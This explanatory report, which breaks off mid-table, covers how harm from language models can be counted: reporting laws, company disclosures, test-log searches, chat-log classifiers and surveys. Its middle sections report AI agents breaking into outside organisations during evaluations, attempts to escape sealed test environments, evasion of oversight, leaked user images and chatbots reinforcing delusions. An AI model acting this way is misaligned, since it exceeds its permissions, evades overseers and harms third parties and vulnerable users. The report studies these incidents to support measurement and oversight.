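Companies that run language models hold records that journalists cannot see, including user complaints, logs of what their systems did and users' conversations. Companies choose to publish some of this information. Since 2025, a few laws have also required AI companies to report the most serious cases to a government office. How much these reports can add to an estimate of total harm depends on who must report, which events count, who receives the reports and whether outsiders can see the numbers.

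### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the largest language models. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The best-known American laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both apply to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

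| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What counts | Serious incidents, including the death of one person | Serious incidents, including the death of one person | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
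| To whom | The EU's AI Office | National authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Barely | Yes | No |

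The AI Office has been able to enforce Article 55 since August 2026. Article 73 was due to apply from the same month, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so Article 73 covers few systems for now. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary.

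No authority appears to have published a count of reports under any of these laws by early December 2026. The California Office of Emergency Services' listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the state's first yearly report and shows none filed. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests in both states. Mengesha and colleagues note that in Europe, reports under the two articles go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

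Even perfect compliance in California would produce few reports, because the four kinds of critical safety incident are so narrow:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk", which means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.
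- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Suppose that 1,000 people killed themselves in a year, each after long conversations with a chatbot that encouraged them. Each death would be a separate incident, far below the threshold of 50, and the other three categories don't fit well either. The EU's definition is more useful because one death is enough and the model's contribution can be indirect. But the developer would report a death only if it learned of it and accepted that its model may have played a part. None of these laws covers a wrong answer that costs someone a few hundred euros.

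One prominent incident has already tested the California law, SB 53. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal evaluation its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a state official told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

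Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law probably did not apply. Three of the four categories require kinds of actual harm that didn't occur. The fourth requires both deception outside a test designed to elicit it and evidence of increased catastrophic risk. They object that a company often cannot know whether these conditions hold without an investigation, which a report is supposed to start. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, later asked California to strengthen it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to carry out the law, also say that California still has to secure fuller reporting of serious incidents.

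A total of zero in California's first yearly report would be weak evidence even about serious incidents, and no evidence about ordinary harm to users.

### Why companies avoid writing harm down

Thresholds are only part of the problem, because a company may decide not to create a record at all. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that few companies share incidents eight years after he began the work that became the AI Incident Database, and he attributes this to liability. Someone who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and a court can order a company to hand over its internal documents. A careful account of what went wrong, who was hurt and why can therefore help opposing lawyers as much as it helps engineers. This discourages reporting by the organisations best placed to understand a failure.

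McGregor thinks this pressure is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. Companies do keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without calling anything a harm.

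His argument is about incentives, and he doesn't measure how much goes unrecorded. If he is right, the reporting probability for company data should fall as lawsuits multiply. Since more harm would lead to more lawsuits, and so to fewer records, the data would then misrepresent the trend in harm as well as the total. The incident analogues could partly solve this. Outside researchers with access to a random sample of complaints could decide which ones describe harm events, so the company wouldn't have to label them.

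McGregor proposes that governments begin with AI security incidents, such as attacks on or by AI systems. Governments have coordinated data on software vulnerabilities for decades, and most people accept that sharing it helps companies as well as the public. Collecting data that could increase powerful companies' liabilities is politically harder, so he would extend reporting to other harms only after governments have built up the capacity. He advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability.

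This may well be the most achievable route, but at first it would not cover the most common harms. Even a complete register of AI security incidents would leave out people who followed bad medical advice or became dependent on a chatbot. The advice to companies also has a drawback, because information that stays with the lawyers is hard for an injured person or an epidemiologist to get.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including nuclear power and pesticides. They found that a single system seldom serves both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer information. They suggest that serving both may require separate systems, such as a voluntary one for employees and another that lets citizens trigger audits.

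Reporting systems can capture most incidents in the right conditions. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared with a median of 6% for the drug side effects that Hazell and Shakir reviewed. Most of the wildlife reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7%. SB 53 also lets members of the public report, but it requires the state to review only the reports that developers send. Bird strikes are also easy to recognise and usually nobody's fault, which is true of few chatbot harms.

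### What companies tell their investors

Liability can also push companies towards disclosure. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether harm from AI appears in these filings.

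They took 9,001 incidents from the three main news-based databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' warnings into 24 types of risk, and their labels closely matched those of human coders on samples. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed both before and after the event. The researchers could check whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand, and whether its next filing warned of the risk or reported the incident itself.

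| Was the type of risk disclosed? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Google's Gemini told a student to die, and this incident belongs in the first row because Alphabet had already warned investors about harmful output. The last row includes a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Overall, the filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false output and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A company that issued many warnings might match some incidents by luck, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents. By chance alone, 29% of the harms to society would have had a prior warning, but only 1% actually did.

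Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record the risks companies face rather than the harm people suffer. This fits the legal standard, under which a harm that costs the company nothing isn't material. They observed only filings, so they cannot rule out that some companies left out costs they should have disclosed.

The matching is also loose, because a general sentence about inaccurate AI output counts as disclosure of any later incident of that type, however severe. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). All of these cases involve incidents the press had already found, so we can't tell from this share how many others the companies knew about.

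The share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. It fell because the number of incidents with a disclosure rose steeply, while the number without one stayed at about 25 to 35 a quarter. Companies added many warnings after ChatGPT came out, and these then matched more of the new incidents.

The gaps are larger for language models than on average. OpenAI is not in the sample because it was not registered with the SEC, although the databases link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no registered company. A large share of the disclosed failures involve Tesla's driver-assistance systems, while filings by Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly omit the risk of people relying too much on chatbots or using them unsafely. An analyst can use these documents to learn which harms cost companies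 money, but not to count cases.

### Waiting for reports and searching for cases

Companies made voluntary disclosures more often in the autumn of 2026. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, OpenAI published six cases in mid-September, along with a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing more. In some of these cases, models had acted without authorisation, coordinated with other models or evaded oversight. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October.

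*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a late-September Axios report based on unnamed sources, put the number of episodes under investigation far higher, at tens of thousands across OpenAI and Anthropic. In each one, a model had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, either in internal tests or in real use. Most were not known to have caused harm.

The reporting probability can't be estimated by dividing the 19 published cases by the at least 20,000 under investigation, which would give less than 0.1%. The larger figure covers two companies and includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave. OpenAI presumably chose the 19 because they were more serious. The comparison does show that a count depends strongly on the method. Searching the logs turns up thousands of cases, most of which may not be harm events, whereas relying on disclosures turns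 up only a handful.

Counts from these reports depend on the unit as much as counts from the news-based databases do. In the Hugging Face break-in, about 700 agents took part in an attack on one company, which an analyst could count as one incident, one victim or 700 misbehaving agents. In another of OpenAI's cases, its agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, so one incident may have harmed dozens of people.

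#### Three intrusions in 141,000 runs

Anthropic's response to the Hugging Face break-in is a clearer example of active surveillance because it has a denominator. The company searched the records of more than 141,000 evaluation runs for signs that a model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. It found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Associated Press). The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before the review. Two of the three organisations said they had not noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, so a passive system that relied on victims' reports would have received one at most.

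Three events in 141,000 runs is a rate of about 21 per million. With so few events, chance alone makes that rate very uncertain. If the events are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The 95% interval for the expected number is then 0.62 to 8.77. At the lower end, a review would find three or more events only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end it would find three or fewer equally rarely. Dividing both ends by 141,000 gives

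0.62 / 141,000 to 8.77 / 141,000 = about 4 to 62 intrusions per million runs

The upper end of the interval is 14 times the lower end, and the real uncertainty is probably greater. Runs of the same exercise share a setup, so one mistake in it can affect many runs, and the events are then not independent. The interval also does not account for intrusions that the reviewers missed.

All three cases occurred in tests where Anthropic had told the model to break into a fictional target as a hacking exercise. Asking a chatbot for a recipe or a cover letter doesn't create a similar opportunity for harm, so multiplying this rate by the number of everyday conversations would give a meaningless total. The rate might apply to future tests of the same kind with similar models and safeguards, but Anthropic has good reason to change the safeguards.

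Even among tests, the rate depends on the definition of a case. Mills reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to get out of its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one experiment, about 700 times the rate of the three intrusions. But that figure is for attempts, and the task was impossible to complete without leaving the environment. Most such attempts are at worst near misses, which need to be treated separately in an estimate of realised harm.

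Active surveillance has its own weakness, because the count grows as investigators search more. The sources for the Axios report said the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands, and because the investigations are still going on, this could happen even without new episodes. To get a rate comparable between years, a company would have to search a random sample of known size each time, using the same definition and methods. Companies can also apply this to everyday conversations, as OpenAI has done for signs of suicidal thinking.

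### Fraud complaints and detected images

Two American reporting systems that predate chatbots now publish figures on AI. They receive far more reports than the AI laws are likely to produce, but neither was built to measure harm from language models.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints from victims of online fraud. Its report on 2025 was the first to count complaints involving AI. There were about 22,000, with losses of about $893 million, out of roughly a million complaints of all kinds. A single year cannot show a trend. The next count is likely to be higher even if fraud stays the same, because victims and staff usually use a new category more as they become aware of it.

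The reported level could be too low or too high. Many people who lose money never complain to the FBI. Those who do must suspect that AI was involved, and a well-written message from a language model gives them little reason to. Other victims may blame AI for a scam that a person carried out unaided. The category also includes cloned voices and fake videos, so only an unknown part of it concerns language models. The $893 million is the loss in cases that involved AI, not the loss AI caused. Some of those fraudsters would have succeeded with an ordinary email, so an estimate of burden would need an attributable fraction here too.

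The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house, runs the second system. US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC when they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to look for it. The number of reports that NCMEC linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

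The last of these increases, roughly fifteenfold, mostly reflects a change in who reports and what they detect. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had made the vast majority of the 2025 reports, after scanning data it had collected for training AI models and finding matches with known abuse images. Those images showed the abuse of real children and were not generated by AI. Amazon's scanning may have prevented harm by keeping them out of the training data, but the resulting reports make it look as if AI-generated abuse rose sharply that year.

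The earlier rise, from 4,700 to 67,000, is harder to interpret. Image generators improved and spread in those years, so there was probably more abuse material to find, but companies may also have become better at finding and labelling it. An analyst could partly separate these explanations by following only companies that reported in both years with the same detection tools, and by counting generated images separately from refused requests and old images in training data. The result would still mostly concern image generators and provide little evidence about systems that only produce text.

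## Estimates from chat logs

Chatbot companies store their users' conversations, so they can search these everyday conversations for signs of harm, much as Anthropic searched its test runs for intrusions. They also know how many users and conversations they have, which gives them the denominator that news-based databases lack. OpenAI and Anthropic have published estimates made this way.

### Sampling, classifying and checking

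People can read only a tiny part of these logs. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a small OpenAI team that reads ChatGPT messages cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. To estimate a prevalence, a company can instead draw a random sample of users or conversations and have a classifier, often a language model, label each one according to a written definition. People then label part of the sample to find out how often the classifier is wrong. The company corrects the share of positive labels for those errors and multiplies it by the total number of users or conversations.

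OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress, as of October 2025:

| Possible signs of | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two rows come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The rows can't be added, because some users show more than one kind of sign. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

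OpenAI wrote the definitions and had outside mental health experts review them. It doesn't give a sample size, a margin of error or its classifiers' error rate, or state whether it corrected the shares for misclassified conversations. It warns that the estimates "may change materially" and that small differences in method have a large effect when the conversations are this rare.

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer prevalence figures by early December 2026. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a higher number of weekly users, more than 900 million, but no new shares. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, covers how much time they spend on ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), less than 2% of them use it for over three hours at a stretch. Anyone who applies the 0.15% to late 2026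 is assuming that the share stayed the same while the user base grew and the models changed.

### Why false alarms matter so much

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.15% and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, which would be very good for such a vague target. Of a million users, 1,500 are true cases, and the classifier flags 1,350 of them. It also mistakenly flags about 1,000 of the other 998,500. In total it flags about 2,350 people, or 0.235% of users, and only 57% of the flags are right.

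OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. When a disease is that rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in distress.

If the error rates are known, an analyst can correct for them. The flagged share is made up of true cases and false alarms, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes in the form:

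flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for the prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0015, the true 0.15%. But the answer depends heavily on the specificity, which nobody knows exactly. The table applies the correction to the same flagged share of 0.235% under different assumptions.

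| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.15% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 99.7% | Below zero |
| 45% | 99.9% | 0.30% |

If the specificity is really 99.8%, the estimate for 800 million users falls from 1.2 million people a week to about 310,000. Halving the sensitivity only doubles the estimate. If the result is below zero, the assumed error rates can't be right, because they imply more false alarms than there were flags.

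If OpenAI's 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania is the share of users flagged, uncorrected for errors, then false alarms can't exceed 0.07% of users, and the specificity must be at least about 99.93%. Even with specificity that high, most or all of the flags could be wrong.

#### How much checking by hand is enough

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from a set of human-labelled examples and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. For rare events, the set has to be very large. Suppose reviewers read the conversations of 10,000 users who are not in distress and find that the classifier wrongly flagged 10 of those users. The estimated specificity is then 99.9%, with a 95% interval from about 99.82% to 99.95%, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.21%.

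Small sets of labelled examples are adequate only for estimating how often common events occur. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, applies the correction to a language model that judged whether two review comments made a similar point. The model was right on 91 of the 94 pairs that people had labelled as different, a specificity of 96.8%. Any flagged share below 3.2% is therefore corrected to zero. This matters little when similar comments are common, but a classifier checked this way could not detect a prevalence of 0.15%.

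An easier way to deal with false alarms is to check a sample of the flags. If reviewers read a random 1,000 flagged cases and confirm 57%, the margin of error is only about three percentage points. Multiplying the flagged share by the confirmed share gives the prevalence of detected cases, here about 0.135%. Missed cases are much harder to find. The example has 150 among nearly a million unflagged users, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 6,650 unflagged users to find one.

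Testers can get around this by planting cases. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests of the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert came. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after the accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the tests, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. It also said that alerts came only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

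This is a test of an alert system, which may need stronger evidence to flag a case than a classifier that only counts cases. The test therefore doesn't give the sensitivity of the classifier behind the 0.15% figure. OpenAI could run the same kind of test on that classifier and publish the result.

Without such a test, a low flagged share can be badly misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling customers' transactions. The model detected only about a fifth of the known types of failure, and in one batch it flagged nothing. No correction can recover the number of failures in that batch from a count of zero.

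### From a week to a year

A weekly prevalence doesn't give the number of people affected over a year. If the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share is also 0.15%. If every user instead has an independent 0.15% chance each week, the share who show signs at least once in 52 weeks is

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52 = 7.5%

With 800 million users, the range is from 1.2 million people to 60 million, without any change in the weekly figure.

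The truth is presumably in between, since suicidal crises often recur but seldom last all year. The yearly share is roughly 52 times the weekly share, divided by the average number of weeks in which an affected person shows signs. If that average is 4 weeks, the yearly share is about 2%, and if it is 10 weeks, it is about 0.8%. These figures assume a fixed group of users, but people join and leave, so more people use ChatGPT at some time in a year than in any one week.

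OpenAI could settle the question by counting distinct accounts over a longer period, if it keeps the necessary records. Until it does, the weekly figure is more useful for estimating burden than for counting people. A weekly prevalence of 0.15% comes to 7.8 weeks with signs of suicidal planning per 100 users per year, however those weeks are distributed among users. But a single conversation can place a user in the weekly count, so a flagged week is not necessarily a week of illness.

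### Distress, bad replies and harm

OpenAI's 0.15% is an estimate of the share of users in distress. Many of them would be in the same distress if ChatGPT did not exist, and some may feel better after using it. To estimate harm, an analyst also needs to know how often these users receive an undesired response (a reply that expert reviewers judge unsafe or inappropriate for someone in distress) and how often such a reply leads to injury, lasting delusion or some other loss.

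OpenAI measured undesired responses from an updated GPT-5 in three ways. It compared the model with the August 2025 version in live use, had clinicians compare the model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, and automatically scored the model on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations for each type of distress.

| | Fall in undesired responses, live use | Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings | Acceptable replies in automated tests, before and after |
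|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

All three methods found an improvement, but none measures how many undesired responses occur in ordinary use. OpenAI chose the test conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the 9% of replies that were still unacceptable in the suicide and self-harm tests can't be multiplied by 1.2 million users. The figures for live use give only the relative change, which is consistent with very different totals. A 65% fall would reduce the number of these users getting an undesired response each week from 240,000 to 84,000 if the initial rate was 20%, or from 24,000 to 8,400 if it was 2%.

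Experts also disagree about which responses are undesired. The clinicians, who rated more than 1,800 replies in all, agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on hard cases. They might agree more often on typical ones, but a different panel could have produced a noticeably different rate of undesired responses.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) again reports relative figures. After another update, safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It also describes the risk that a user may give subtle signs of danger in one conversation and make a harmless-looking request in the next. A classifier that examines each conversation separately would miss this risk.

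There is no comparable figure for harm. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), about people who turn to chatbots in a mental health crisis, cites both the 0.15% and the small number of publicly documented failures, and concludes that the overall prevalence of such failures remains unclear. Neither number alone gives a usable estimate of harm, because most people in the 0.15% may be unharmed and most harm may never become public.

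#### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic's data come closer to measuring harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", which they define as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's values.

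A transcript seldom reveals what a user values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the potential is mild if a chatbot fails to correct a wrong statistic and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes up information. The researchers separately rated conditions that might make harm more likely, such as the user's vulnerability. They also looked for "actualized" disempowerment, such as when a user acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

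| | Share of conversations | In 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.33% | about 5,000 |
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | about 1,100 |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% | about 720 |
| Signs of actions against the user's values | 0.018% | about 270 |

The rows correspond loosely to distress, undesired responses and harm. The third row is not a subset of the second, because the researchers also looked for actual distortion in moderate cases. Some users in the two lower rows cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them, and some lost money or damaged their health. A transcript can't show whether they would have done so without Claude.

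Sharma and colleagues think the rates of actual disempowerment are probably lower bounds, because they had access only to single conversations, and a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. Most users with distorted beliefs continued to hold them. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss many of these cases.

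False alarms could make the rates too high. The 95% interval for actually distorted beliefs is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it accounts only for sampling error. If the whole procedure wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those mistakes alone could produce the entire figure. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human labels, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation as mild would meet it for all but the severe cases. The researchers warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

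They also calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs, assuming that its users and replies resemble Claude's. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, where the rate of moderate or severe potential was below 1%, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic estimate that only 2.9% of Claude conversations were for emotional support, companionship and similar purposes. Applying the rate for each subject to another chatbot's own mix of subjects would give a better estimate for that chatbot. Epidemiologists make the same kind of adjustment when they compare populations of different ages. The result would still be a number of conversations rather than people, since one person can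 have many conversations.

The change over time is harder to interpret than the level. In more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't explain all of the increase. But users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

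### Models judging models

Anthropic used one Claude model to screen the conversations and a stronger one to classify those that remained. About 60% of the conversations were with a third Claude model. Using Claude models for classification is efficient and protects privacy, but it is partly circular. If Claude models tend to treat a certain conspiracy story as plausible, that tendency may both lead the chatbot to support the story and keep the classifier from flagging the reply.

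The usual defence is to compare the judge with people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended products were really in a catalogue. The judge's net error was almost the same for a model from its own vendor (−0.041) as for the other three (−0.039), so it showed no sign of favouritism. However, whether a product is in a catalogue is a matter of fact, and a judge that is fair about that could easily still be biased about what counts as a delusion. The human labellers could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

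*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that one set of human labels can be used to compare several models only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on all of them. Suppose that 10% of replies are undesired both before and after an update, but the new replies sound more professional, so the judge detects 60% of the undesired ones instead of 90%. Ignoring false alarms, the share of replies flagged falls from 9% to 6%, which looks like a one-third reduction even though the true rate hasn't changed. OpenAI's clinicians also found fewer undesired responses from the new model, which gives some protection against this error, but they compared it with a different predecessor.

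Tempest-Walters wants to standardise such measurements so that they can be compared. He cites cholesterol testing as a precedent. Early tests gave inconsistent results, and researchers could reliably link cholesterol to heart disease only after a US government programme established a common reference method across more than 500 laboratories. He proposes recording each exchange between a professional and an AI system in eight fields: the task, the AI's conclusion, its reasons, the severity of a possible error, two scores for agreement with policy and with evidence, whether the professional overrode the AI, and any corrected answer. A language model would fill in most of these fields.

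He acknowledges the circularity and proposes safeguards. The judge should come from a different family of models than the system it scores, and should work from a written scale and reference documents. Its scores should agree with experts' scores (a weighted kappa of at least 0.61) and stay stable when it repeats the task before anyone relies on them. Further tests would check whether it favours long answers, confident answers or answers from models in its own family.

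So far he has tried this on only 19 fictional rheumatology cases. For each case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored treatment plans by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists, then scored them all again. Policy scores were identical in both rounds 84% of the time, and evidence scores 81% of the time. On a measure of repeatability where 1 is perfect, the results were 0.83 and 0.77, both above his threshold of 0.75.

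This establishes that the judge is fairly consistent, but it could be repeating the same mistakes. Tempest-Walters has not yet compared the judge's scores with those of an independent panel. That comparison seems important because the specialists' plans scored slightly lower than GPT-4's on evidence, apparently for giving brief reasons and drawing on knowledge missing from the guideline the judge used.

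The scheme is also meant for regulated work, which has written policies, an evidence base and a professional who can object. Someone confiding in a consumer chatbot has none of these. The prompts and definitions that Sharma and colleagues published so that other companies could repeat their analysis are the closest thing to a common method for consumer chatbots. If several companies applied them to random samples of their users, with the same judge and blind human checks, their rates would at least measure the same thing. But the rates would all be affected by the judge's errors, so close agreement between companies would be only weak evidence that the rates were right.

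## Surveys and health records

Chat logs cover only the people who use a product, and they stop when the conversation ends. If someone stops taking medication on a chatbot's advice, or loses money to a fraudster who used one, the log probably won't show it. Surveys can reach people who never use chatbots, including those with only ambient exposure, and health records describe what happened to patients later. Both sources still depend on someone noticing that a chatbot played a part and mentioning it.

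### How many people use chatbots, and for what

The 57% figure Parikh and colleagues use for personal use of generative AI comes from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits mainly from random samples of US addresses. According to Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, 1,163 adults answered the questions in the last week of June 2025. Random sampling error for that many people is about three percentage points, but the figure has other sources of error. Only about 24% of the households NORC approached joined the panel, and weighting by age or education may not fully correct for the absence of those that didn't. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as using AI.

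Estimates for small groups are less certain. In the same survey, 17% of adults used AI for health, ranging from 9% of Hispanic adults to 30% of Black adults. Parikh and colleagues call these group figures suggestive because each group had few respondents. One group, which combines several smaller ethnic groups, had 112 respondents, of whom 30% used AI daily. The 95% interval for that share is about 21% to 39%, even before allowing for weighting. The health category also includes fitness apps and symptom checkers, which may not use language models.

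Surveys that ask different questions can get the same result by coincidence. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* describes a Census Bureau survey from the same month that also found 57%. But the Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months for any purpose, including work and school.

Use is also growing so quickly that these figures soon go out of date. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. The 2026 survey had 5,119 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 points, so the rise is too large to be due to chance, although a change in the wording of the question may explain some of it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that personal use of AI rose at every level of education between April and November 2025.

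Estimates of how many people use AI for health differ more. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 25% of the more than 5,500 US adults Gallup surveyed in late 2025 had used AI for health information or advice. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults around the beginning of March 2026 and found that 32% had done so in the past year alone, including 16% who had sought advice on mental health. Either use grew fast that winter or people recalled different things when answering the two questions.

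Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 37% of adults in Britain have used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing, based on a poll of 2,000 people in October and November 2025. PIF's *Mind publishes new resources on impact of AI on mental health* reports research for another charity, Mind, which found that one in five had done so in the last 12 months. An analyst who applied a harm rate per user from another source would estimate almost twice as many harm events with the first figure as with the second.

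How researchers recruit respondents can matter even more. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 85% of 960 participants from an online panel had used ChatGPT, far above Pew's figure for all chatbots. The researchers suspect that mentioning generative AI in the invitation's title attracted people already interested in it. A survey invitation that mentioned "AI harms" would probably attract people who had a harm to report.

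### Encountering harm and being harmed

Surveys that ask about harm differ most in what they count as harm. The table shows four examples.

| What respondents reported | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
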